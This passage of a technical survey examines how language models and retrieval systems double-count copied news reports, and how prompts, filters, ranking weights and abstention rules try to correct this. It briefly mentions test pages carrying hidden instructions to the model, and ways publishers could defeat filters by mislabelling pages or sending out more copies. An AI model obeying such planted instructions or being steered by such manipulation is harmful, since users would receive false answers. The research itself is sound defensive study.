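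*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on one primary source as when each report had its own. This held even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap in the medical cases: it could identify the independent trial but didn't apply the distinction when it assessed the evidence. People in the warehouse-fire study also preferred independent reports but gave them little more weight.

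Similar mistakes need not have the same cause. Enke and Zimmermann found that most of their participants had the mathematical skills to answer correctly, but many failed to notice the overlap or think through its consequences. Drawing their attention to the underlying independent information improved their estimates considerably.

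## Instructions and filters that try to correct the weighting

The simplest way to correct a language model's weighting is to add a sentence to the prompt that points out the shared source. Developers can also change how the prompt arranges the evidence, or remove or reweight pages before the model reads them.

### Notes about a shared source

Metales and colleagues tried such a sentence with their claims about invented people. After the reports, they added a note saying that all of them were reprints of one wire story and therefore one source. In another version, they replaced the note with a table listing each report's outlet and original wire story, but gave no instructions for using this information. The figures below are the shares of false claims each model accepted.

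| Judge | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note | Three reprints with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A model that counted the wire story once would accept the labelled reprints as often as it accepted one report, but none of the four models did. phi4 hardly responded to either the note or the table, and Llama 3.2 responded only to the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It had accepted 64% of the claims after one unlabelled report, but with the note it accepted none of them and none of the true claims about invented people.

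The forced choice between True and False explains part of this. When the models could also answer Unsure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Unsure for every claim that came with the note, compared with 89% of claims after a single report. The note therefore had roughly the right effect on this model when it could abstain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded much more strongly to labels that lowered the value of the evidence than to labels that raised it. A false note that the three reprints were independent left its acceptance at 0.69. But when the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 1.00 to 0.36. A publisher would gain little by falsely labelling its copies as independent, but a detector that misclassified independent reports as copies could lead the model to reject true news.

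### The count-once instruction

A note that reports share a source leaves the model to work out what that implies. Shao and colleagues instead gave the model an explicit rule. In their test with three reports of reliability 0.65 from each of two sources, they told it to count only the earliest original report from each source and ignore the others.

This rule is exact for copies, but it discards good evidence if the errors in one source's reports are independent. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and all six reports are yes. If all their errors are independent, the probability of yes should be 0.98, but the rule uses only two reports and gives 0.78. A system with a cut-off of 0.9 would then abstain when it should answer. The rule can even favour the wrong answer. If each source's earliest report is no and its other two are yes, the correct probability of yes is 0.78 at any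 correlation below 1, but the rule gives 0.22.

The table shows the instruction's effect when reports from the same source were in fact independent. The error is the average squared distance from the correct posterior, and an answer counts as matching the rule if it came within 0.001 of the rule's result.

| Model | Answers that matched the rule | Error without the instruction | Error with the instruction |
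|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | 0.079 | 0.065 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule perfectly and got worse, because their answers had been correct before. GPT-6 Luna improved, although it hardly followed the rule. Its answers matched the rule's in 165 cases, but in 164 of them the rule's answer was the prior, which the model often repeated anyway.

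The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 show most clearly that following the rule and being calibrated are different. The model matched the rule 727 times out of 744 when same-source reports were independent and 729 times out of 744 when they were pure copies. The instruction increased its error by 0.030 with independent reports but reduced it by 0.030 with copies, from 0.031 to 0.001. It increased the error by 0.007 at a correlation of 0.3 and reduced it by 0.010 at 0.6.

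Shao and colleagues break down the error of an instructed model as follows:

error with the instruction = the rule's own error + squared departure from the rule + cross term

The cross term is negative if the model's departures from the rule tend towards the correct posterior. For GPT-6 Luna with independent reports, the first two terms add up to 0.044 + 0.034 = 0.078. Its actual error was 0.065, so its departures from the rule partly offset the rule's own error.

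Whether the instruction is worth using therefore depends on the model and the mix of evidence. If every group of same-source reports were either all copies or fully independent, Claude Haiku 5.5 would benefit from the instruction only when at least about half the groups were copies, and Claude Opus 5.5 would not benefit whatever the proportion.

A milder note stated that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting. It never increased any of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002, but it reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's error on pure copies by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the count-once instruction.

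### Testing whether an instruction helps

A developer rarely knows the correct posterior for real questions, so Shao and colleagues propose running the system with and without the instruction on questions with known answers and comparing the Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Even a perfect forecaster has a positive Brier score on uncertain questions, but this unavoidable part is the same in both runs, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. The difference estimates how much closer the instruction brings the answers to the correct posterior.

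Suppose a system assigns a claim a probability of 0.97 when six copied reports justify only 0.78, and the instruction lowers the probability to 0.78. The average Brier score should fall by about 0.04. Individual outcomes are noisy, so it would take about 70 labelled questions of this kind to distinguish the improvement from zero with 95% confidence. A correction half as large would need about four times as many.

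Shao and colleagues recommend adopting the instruction only if the entire confidence interval for the improvement is above a margin that covers the cost of the extra tokens. GPT-6 Luna would fail this test at every correlation above zero, because its interval for the improvement included zero in those cases. They also recommend repeating the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. The test questions need a realistic mix of copies and separate reports, because a set of only copies would make count-once look better than it is.

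### Structured records and a weighting rule

Another approach sets out the facts about each source before asking for a judgement. Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models on their 500 fictional scenarios with added text. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, another listed them in a structured record organised by source, and a third added a general rule for weighing evidence to that record. A control version added irrelevant text of similar length.

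In the original prompts, swapping the observers' past accuracy shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 1.0 percentage point. The shift rose to 25.6 points with the prose restatement, 25.2 with the structured record, and 64.4 with the rule added to the record. For Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 4.6 points in the original prompts to 17.8 with the record and 65.0 with the rule added. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never shifted by more than 0.6 points, but the rule raised its response to whether reports came from separate original records, from 36.2 points to 58.2.

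The same rule thus corrected different things in different models. As a side effect, it reduced Qwen3.5-27B's response to the time of an event by 11.8 points. All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled it. On the other questions, the larger responses show that the models used the information more, but not that they gave it the right weight.

The order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 41.8 points with the original prompt and by 16.0 points in the control, which only added irrelevant text. A developer who compared the structured record only with the original prompt would wrongly credit the record with that improvement.

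### Grouping passages by source

Liu and colleagues change the evidence the model reads instead of telling it how to weigh that evidence. Their method starts from a list of which passages belong together, removes exact copies within each group, and joins the remaining passages into one record per group for the model to read. Adding another exact copy to a group leaves the prompt byte-for-byte identical, so no model can respond to the addition.

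Unlike the count-once instruction, this method keeps any new information from later passages. If one article says the executive resigned and another from the same source gives the date of the board meeting, both facts stay in the record. In the experiments, joining four different passages from one document raised the probability of the answer they supported by 3 to 30 percentage points over the first passage alone.

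The method depends on correct grouping. A false split turns one source into several records, and a false merge combines separate sources into one. These errors initially shifted the models' answers by roughly 10 to 30 points, but by only 0.6 to 13.3 points when the prompts had the same layout and length, so layout accounted for much of the original effect.

The researchers then wrote records in different genres that all repeated one marketing brief for a fictional product. Splitting these records raised support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. They also tested records from four separate sources, such as a laboratory and a consumer panel. For Qwen3-8B, merging these lowered support by 41 points with the records in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order. Grouping ensures that each source gets only one record but doesn't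 control how much weight a model gives that record.

### One report from each chain of copies

Metales and colleagues tested a filter that links copies into chains and shows the judge only the earliest report from each chain. They inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and looked for copies with their text comparison and their entity test, which compares names and figures. Each run contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones. The table shows the share of each that the judges accepted.

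| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| False, spread by reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| False, spread by model rewrites | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| False, rewrites with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| False, from two coordinating sources | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

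When model rewrites spread the false claims, the filter kept phi4 from accepting about 90 of them per run, but it also kept phi4 from accepting about 12 true claims. With the filter, Llama 3.2 avoided about as many false claims but lost about 52 true ones. Copies had spread many of the true claims too, and Llama 3.2 had accepted them because they were repeated. The results for reprints somewhat overstate the filter's performance, because the researchers had originally found those chains with the same text comparison the filter uses.

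Filtering can do little when a model readily accepts a claim after a single report. In an earlier simulation with copied claims, filtering reduced the share of false claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted from 0.75 to 0.65. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted single reports less readily, the share fell from 0.63 to 0.47. With filtering, both models lost about 1% of true claims or less.

The researchers also replaced the judge with a version of the two-source rule, accepting any claim that appeared in two chains. This rule accepted only half of the true claims, because the other half came from a single chain. It also treated any copy that the text comparison missed as a second source. In the simulation, the comparison caught 92% of edited reprints, so the chance of missing at least one copy out of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. With twenty copies the chance would be 81%, so a publisher could defeat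 the rule by sending out more copies. Misses tend to cluster in practice, which lowers these figures but still gives publishers a reason to send more.

### Reliability weights in the search ranking

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon intervene earlier still, when the system chooses which pages to retrieve. They multiply each page's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its source type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. The system takes the fifteen most similar pages, reorders them by weighted score and keeps the top five.

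On ten health questions and 120 documents, the share of relevant pages among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of deliberately misleading pages fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 and rose on two of the questions. The researchers chose the weights by hand and note that a publisher could evade them by mislabelling a page as a more reputable type.

The score contains no term for copying. Suppose four established newspapers reprint one story, a blog has its own source, and all five pages match the question equally well. Every reprint ranks above the blog, so keeping only the top four pages would discard the only independent report.

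An optional smoothing step could give a page more weight when it is copied. For each of the page's three nearest neighbours, the step adds a tenth of the neighbour's weight multiplied by its similarity to the page. Exact copies have the highest possible similarity, so a user-generated page with a weight of 0.40 and three copies of itself as neighbours would rise to 0.52.

A reliability of 0.5 would make a page worthless as evidence, but a weight of 0.5 only lowers the page's rank. If the page is still among the top five, the model reads it like any other.

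### Estimating sources in a shared memory

Lin and colleagues' Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA) is a system for AI agents that share a memory. Several agents may store summaries of the same observation, and these later look like separate support for it. A trained network uses recorded links between entries to spread each retrieved entry over six "slots" that represent possible underlying sources.

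The presence of a slot depends on the entry that fits it best, not on the number of entries assigned to it. If *p* is each slot's share of the total presence, then

effective number of sources = 1 / Σp²

Suppose four entries repeat one observation and a fifth records another. If the network assigns them correctly, two slots are equally present, and the effective number is 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. Adding more copies doesn't change this number. CAMA also averages the support for an answer within each slot, so copies can't add support.

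If the evidence seems too thin or too divided, CAMA can search again with a new query or follow a recorded link back to an earlier entry, up to three times. Following a link may lower the effective number by revealing that two entries have the same origin.

In tests on the MemoryAgentBench benchmark where redundant entries outnumbered those supporting the correct answer, CAMA found the correct answer 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.7% for plain RAG and 60.7% for the best competing method. Its score for sensitivity to added copies was 7.8, compared with 41.2 for plain RAG. Removing the slots raised that score to 32.7, but removing the recorded links raised it only to 13.8, so the network could often detect redundancy from content. CAMA used about four and a half times as many tokens as plain RAG.

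The researchers created the redundant entries by paraphrasing and summarising known sources, so the results provide little evidence about shared origins that leave no trace in the text. CAMA also cannot abstain. When it has used up its extra searches, it returns the most probable answer even if the effective number of sources is still too low.

### Scoring sources by their agreement

Systems that search the open web seldom have recorded links or a history of each source's accuracy. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a method for this setting called Truthful Text Summarization. The method splits the pages into two groups and drafts a summary of each. A language model breaks each summary into claims, then records whether each page in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't address them. This prevents a page from influencing the claims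 used to test it. The method then drops pages with low scores and writes a new summary from the rest.

The score rewards agreement only if it depends on the claim:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

A page that supports everything agrees with its peers about as often on different claims as on the same claim, so its expected score is zero. Suppose half of the claims are true, and two independent pages are each correct on 80% of all claims. They agree on the same claim with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and on different claims with probability 0.5, so their expected score is the difference, 0.18.

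The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions, with seven pages for each question. Two of the pages gave a wrong answer, and one of those also contained hidden instructions to the model. An ordinary summary answered 25.1% of questions correctly on one set and 15.6% on the other, while the method answered 72.3% and 77.1%. Keeping only the claims that most pages supported gave about 38% on both sets. In another test, the researchers added four pages that contradicted every claim. The method scored these pages near zero, while a majority-based score ranked them highly. The full procedure cost about seven cents per question.

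The mathematical guarantees assume that the pages' errors are independent given the truth. Copied pages break this assumption and get higher scores as a result. Two copies agree on every claim, so if they support half of the claims, their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well above the 0.18 for two good independent pages.

Suppose a search returns four copies of a story that is right about only half of the claims, plus the two independent pages. If the method compares each page with the other five, the expected score is 0.30 for each copy and 0.036 for each independent page. Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.06, so their method would keep the copies and drop the better pages.

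Their experiments couldn't reveal this weakness. For each question, a language model had written four of the correct pages as close paraphrases of one reference answer. The score favoured these pages at least partly because they shared a source, which happened to be correct.

### Sources that coordinate without copying

None of these remedies detects separate outlets that agree on a false claim and write it up independently. In the test with real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of such claims without the copy filter and 61% with it. For Llama 3.2, the filter raised the share of accepted claims that were false from 23% to 30%, because it removed copies of true claims but found no copies of the false ones.

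Scoring sources on many claims doesn't solve the problem either. Five outlets could report falsely on the chief executive's resignation but accurately on everything else, and still score highly under Truthful Text Summarization. If the system then treated their false reports as independent, it would assign the resignation a probability of 0.95 and answer instead of abstaining.

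## When the evidence is too weak to answer

Instructions and filters can't always establish how retrieved pages are related, so a system also needs a rule for when not to answer. The running example has used a cut-off of 0.9 because a wrong answer is worse than none, and the exact figure depends on how much worse.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the answer has a posterior of *p*, giving it earns on average

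p − c(1 − p)

This is better than abstaining only if

p > c/(1 + c)

A penalty of 9 points gives the cut-off of 0.9, a penalty of 1 gives 0.5, and a penalty of 99 gives 0.99. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this approach to Chow, who proposed it in 1970 for pattern recognition.

The rule applies to both answers to a yes-or-no question. The system can report that the executive is staying if the probability of a resignation is below 0.1, and it should abstain between 0.1 and 0.9. With the prior probability of a resignation at 0.2, a single page that denies the resignation raises the probability that the executive is staying from 0.8 to 0.903, just above the 0.9 needed to answer. A single page that reports the resignation leaves the probability of a resignation far below 0.9, so the system should abstain.

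All this assumes that the posterior is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class of data. A developer might similarly set a stricter cut-off for pages of unknown origin. But if a system treats copies as independent reports, its posterior can still exceed almost any cut-off. With ten copies of the resignation story, for example, the posterior is 0.999.

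### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models set *c* to zero. A wrong answer then scores the same as "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because developers train and select them to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for abstaining. Adding a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, since a wrong guess still loses no points when the search fails to settle the question.

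Their remedy is to state the cut-off in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how this changes the incentives. Four models were given 4,326 factual questions, with a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. When only accuracy counted, the precaution lowered all four models' scores, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a mistake, the precaution raised all four scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

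Stating a penalty doesn't ensure that a model responds to it correctly. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found a more basic failure in 12 versions of small open models. With a stated cut-off of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding mainly to the explicit option to abstain. They barely responded to the cut-off, even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

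A developer can avoid this problem by calculating the posterior and applying the cut-off outside the model, as the running example assumes. However, neither approach corrects double counting.

### A cut-off inside the range

If the five pages are independent, they justify a probability of 0.95 that the resignation happened, which is above the cut-off for answering, and reporting it earns 0.45 points on average. If they are copies, the probability is only 0.37, which is below the cut-off, and reporting it loses 5.3 points on average. The system should therefore answer only if, after allowing for the pages' suspicious unanimity, it is at least 92% sure that they are independent.

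When a model isn't sure enough to answer, it can look for more evidence before it abstains. The table starts from the earlier case, in which copying and independence were equally likely at first and five agreeing pages raised the probability of a resignation to 0.42. Each row shows the effect of one further finding that supports the resignation.

| Further evidence | Probability of a resignation |
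|---|---|
| Five more pages of unknown origin | 0.38 |
| One page with a confirmed new root, reliability 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Three such pages, each with its own root | 0.90 |
| A first-hand witness, reliability 0.95 | 0.93 |
| A regulatory filing, reliability 0.99 | 0.99 |

Adding pages of unknown origin lowers the probability, because ten pages that all agree are even more likely to be copies than five. Three pages confirmed to have new original sources are just enough to pass the cut-off.

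The system could instead trace the origins of the five pages it already has. If it learned for certain whether they were copies, it could answer when they were independent and abstain otherwise. But the probability that they are independent is now only 9%, so tracing them is worth 0.09 × 0.45, or about 0.04 points. If the probability of a shared origin were 37%, the rate in the audit of Tencent's assistant, tracing would be worth 0.29 points. Checking the filing is worth 0.90 points however the five pages are related, because a system that repeats what the filing shows is right 99% of the time and loses 9 points the other 1%.

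Tracing is more valuable than this suggests when it leads to the root itself. For example, all five pages might cite the filing, which is much more reliable than an average page. Bara notes that, for any decision, seeing the original evidence is at least as useful as seeing reports derived only from it. But the system must read the original correctly, and the small model in Bara's experiment often misread its memos.

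### Three policies for unknown origins

Sometimes further searching fails or would take too many resources, and the system has to decide whether to answer using the evidence it has. It could average the posterior over the ways the pages might be related, weighting each by its probability. It could answer only if the lowest plausible posterior passes the cut-off. Or it could count each known root once and treat pages with no recorded link as separate.

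In the table below, averaging starts from a 50% prior probability of copying. The lowest posterior is the lower of the posteriors for copied and independent reports. In the last row, the witness is right 98% of the time, each reporter relays the witness's words correctly 90% of the time, and the system has all this information.

| Evidence for the resignation | Correct posterior | Averaging | Lowest posterior | Counting roots |
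|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate reports, reliability 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Five copies with the credit removed, reliability 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Two separate reports, reliability 0.97 | over 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| Two copies with the credit removed, reliability 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 | over 0.99 |
| Three reporters' interviews with one witness | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

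Averaging is the best policy if the starting odds of copying are right for the kind of question being asked. The system abstains too often if those odds overstate copying, and answers from copied reports if they understate it.

Requiring the lowest posterior to pass protects against that, but it makes the system abstain whenever one report would be too weak alone and copying remains possible, which covers most news stories. The policy also needs a list of plausible arrangements, because the lowest posterior for the five pages across every conceivable correlation would be zero. Pages that are each right 70% of the time could be correlated so that they never all report a real resignation.

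De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study a more careful version of this policy. Their decision-maker knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and chooses in advance the strategy whose average result is best in the worst case. In one example, a health agency knows how common coughs and fevers are among patients with Covid and with flu, but not how often the two symptoms occur together. The agency does best in the worst case by basing its decision about a Covid treatment on the cough alone.

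They prove that when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the best strategy is to use the single best source and ignore the rest. If the system's choice is between reporting the resignation and abstaining, five pages, or even a thousand, are therefore no more useful than the best one. Knowing that the pages can be related only through a common origin doesn't help, because a common origin could produce any correlation.

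The result becomes less severe when the system knows more or has more options. De Oliveira and colleagues show that sources whose joint behaviour is known can be treated as one source. Two first-hand witnesses known to be independent, each with a reliability of 0.95, would form a single source with a likelihood ratio of 361, which is more than enough. When the system has more than two actions, different sources may be best for different comparisons between them. The trade newsletter that reports too many resignations is a poor basis for announcing one, but if it denies a resignation, the probability that the executive is staying rises to 0.97.

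Counting roots makes the model abstain too readily in the last row of the table, because it gives three interviews with one very reliable witness the weight of a single, possibly garbled, account. The more serious problem is in the second and fourth rows, where publishers have removed the agency's name and the model answers from copies with great confidence. Treating all pages of unknown origin as one root would prevent this, but the model would then abstain on the first and third rows as well.

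A developer who has measured how often agreeing pages share a root on similar questions should probably average the posteriors. The lowest posterior is safer for claims that someone has a motive to plant, such as rumours about a listed company. Counting roots is suitable when records are nearly complete, as they might be for registered clinical trials.

### What to tell the user

The evidence justifies a probability of 0.37 for the resignation whether it consists of one page that reports it, five copies of that page, or five independent pages, of which three report it and two deny it. The system should abstain in all three cases, but the sensible next step is different in each, and a user who hears only "I don't know" can't tell which case applies.

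If the evidence is thin, the system should name the one report it found and say that it couldn't confirm it. The user can then wait for the filing or look for a better source. If the sources conflict, the system should give both accounts with their dates, since a denial from Monday may be compatible with a resignation on Tuesday. If the pages agree but their origins are unknown, the system should say that five outlets report the resignation and that it couldn't establish whether they had separate sources. A user who knows the outlets may be able to settle that immediately. In each case, attributing the claim to its source, as newsrooms do, lets the system report the claim without endorsing it.

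A system can abstain at the right times without identifying what is wrong with the evidence. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an abstention signal designed to respond to insufficient, misleading and conflicting evidence, but the signal is a single score that doesn't show which of these problems is present.

A prompt in *DUET* (2026) tells agents to write "confirmed in one retrieved source" when only one page they have read contains a figure. This handles thin evidence well, but the prompt also allows "confirmed by multiple sources" as soon as a second page contains the figure. An agent could therefore follow the prompt exactly and still count a news agency story and its reprint as two confirmations.

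### Measuring abstention

A system that never answers makes no mistakes, so its error rate is meaningless without the share of questions it answered. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report both. *Coverage* is the share of questions answered, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. With a penalty of 9 points, they combine into an average score per question:

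score = coverage × (1 − 10 × selective risk)

Answering is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than one answer in ten is wrong. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%, both pooled over cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.85. On a second set, with the calibration still fitted to the first, the system did worse than if it had always abstained.

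Other measures assess the stated probabilities directly. To find the calibration error, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, rewards a system both for calibration and for telling likely claims from unlikely ones, so Terven and colleagues warn that a better score doesn't prove better calibration.

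A system can have a low calibration error and still make the mistake that copies cause. Suppose it faces 1,000 questions like the one about the resignation, each with five pages that agree. The pages are independent for 950 of the questions and copies for the other 50. The system can't distinguish the two cases, so it assigns all 1,000 claims the same probability, 0.92, and answers every question.

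| Questions | Number | Stated confidence | Share correct | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pages | 950 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 431 |
| Copies | 50 | 0.92 | 0.37 | −266 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 165 |

The calibration error is zero, and the selective risk is an acceptable 8%. But the system is wrong on 63% of the 50 questions with copied pages, and on those questions it lost more than half of the points it earned on the others. If it could detect the copies and give those answers a confidence of 0.37, its calibration error would still be zero, but its Brier score would improve from 0.077 to 0.061 and its total score would rise to 431.

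The system's calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If the share with copied pages doubled to 10%, only 89% of its answers would be correct, and it would do better to abstain on everything. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a real example of how badly calibration can fail on a different kind of data. The researchers calibrated a checking layer on one collection of claims and applied it unchanged to answers from a live search pipeline. The search had found no evidence either way for 142 claims, and the layer didn't abstain on any of them.

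An evaluator can expose the overconfidence by asking each question twice, once with five copies of one report and once with five independent reports, and publishing coverage and selective risk separately for the two versions, since averaging them would hide the problem.

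## Whether current abstention methods notice shared sources

The same swap, replacing five independent pages that report the resignation with five copies of one page, can test any abstention method. The method's confidence should fall from 0.95 to 0.37, and a system with a cut-off of 0.9 should stop answering. The published evaluations of the methods below did not include this swap. A few earlier experiments on how models weigh reports come close to it, but whether a method's confidence would fall mostly has to be worked out from what the method computes.

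### Confidence taken from the model

The simplest methods get a confidence score from the model that answers the question. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence, or read the probability it assigns to the words of its answer (token-level confidence). For a third measure, P(True), the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True".

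In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that models use such confidence when they decide whether to abstain. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and no documents, and recorded its token-level confidence. When they repeated the questions with an added option to abstain, GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to abstain.

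To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers measured how Gemma 3 27B's internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. With the strongest push towards low confidence, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions and answered 59.2% of the rest correctly. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and answered 53.7% of the rest correctly. It answered almost three times as many questions in the second case, although it had learned nothing new.

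If repetition raises a model's confidence, it should make the model abstain less. This fits the drop in Unsure answers that Metales and colleagues found after three reprints. Working with small models, Liu and colleagues found that splitting one document into four records made its answer more probable, although the evidence was the same. Five copies and five independent reports are both five records, so swapping one set for the other would probably make little difference to token-level confidence in such models.

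Stated confidence can do better. In Shao and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave almost exact probabilities when the prompt stated each report's source and the correlation between reports. Its probabilities therefore fell by about the right amount as reports became copies. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same information but still counted pure copies almost as if they were independent reports.

### Following a stated cut-off

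A correct confidence figure is of little use if the model doesn't act on it. The small models in Moon's test hardly responded to a higher cut-off when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. Without that option, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 made them abstain 5.5 percentage points *less* often. One version of OLMo 3 was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, declining to answer at one cut-off but answering at a stricter one.

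Larger models may respond more to the confidence cut-off they are given. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained more as the cut-off rose in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, but that it abstained on 47% of questions even when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should hardly ever have abstained at that cut-off.

Moon also applied the cut-off outside the model, to P(True) scores recalibrated on the test questions. The share of questions answered fell as the cut-off rose, as it should, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when the recalibration was fitted to a different set of trivia questions, the same rule with a cut-off of 0.75 scored worse than always abstaining.

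### Sampling one model several times

Another family of methods asks one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and treats disagreement as a warning. *Semantic entropy* groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If a share pᵢ of the samples falls into group *i*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This measure is zero when all the samples agree. It was designed to catch answers that a model makes up arbitrarily, and Terven and colleagues caution that methods based on agreement can miss consistent errors.

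Suppose a model reads the five pages about the resignation and answers five times. Given the pages D and the model itself, the chance that another sample says "resigned" is the same whether or not the executive has resigned:

P(sample | D, resigned) = P(sample | D, staying)

The extra sample therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. More samples give a better estimate of how often this model outputs "resigned" after reading these pages. If every page states plainly that the executive has resigned, nearly every sample will too, so agreement among the samples mostly measures how clearly the pages state an answer. Dietrich and List's jury has several jurors who share the same evidence, whereas these five samples all come from one model.

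Sampling would detect the swap if the model chose its answers in proportion to the correct posterior. Five samples would then all be "resigned" about 75% of the time with independent pages and less than 1% of the time with copies. But such a model would already have discounted the copies, so sampling would only be a compute-intensive way to measure its confidence. If a model repeats the claim on the pages, the entropy is zero in both cases.

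Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model's answers from memory are wrong when all the samples agree, and their entropy is therefore zero. They sampled Qwen3-8B eight times on each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight samples agreed on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

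If eight independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, agreed on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, they would be wrong about once in 880 cases. The MedQA questions have more than two options, so independent witnesses would agree on a wrong answer even less often. Samples from one model are far from independent.

When the model's sampled answers disagreed, the system that Wang and colleagues studied retrieved documents and queried the model again, for up to eight rounds. It also prompted the model to answer "towards lower entropy", which encourages agreement for its own sake. The final level of agreement scored 0.512 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

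### Are samples testimony?

*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model's outputs as testimony and appeals to the idea that agreement between testimonies is a sign of reliability. Its method, Consensus Graphs, samples five long responses and aligns them word by word with an algorithm from biology. Where the responses differ, a second model groups passages that mean the same thing. The method then keeps the passages that appear in a chosen share of the responses and joins them into one answer, or abstains if the remaining text is too fragmentary.

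The method works well for questions that have no good answer. When asked for references supporting false scientific claims, Qwen2.5-72B responded 76% of the time. The rate fell to 11% when the method kept only passages found in at least half of the responses. For questions with false premises, the rate fell from 25% to 11%.

In Bovens and Hartmann's model of one doubtful source, repeated answers are good evidence if an unreliable source would guess afresh each time. A language model that knows of no suitable reference may likewise invent a different one in each sample, and a method based on repetition removes them. But repetition adds nothing if an unreliable source would always say the same thing, as in Claveau's model. A language model repeats itself in this way when it has learned a misconception in training or has just been given a false news story.

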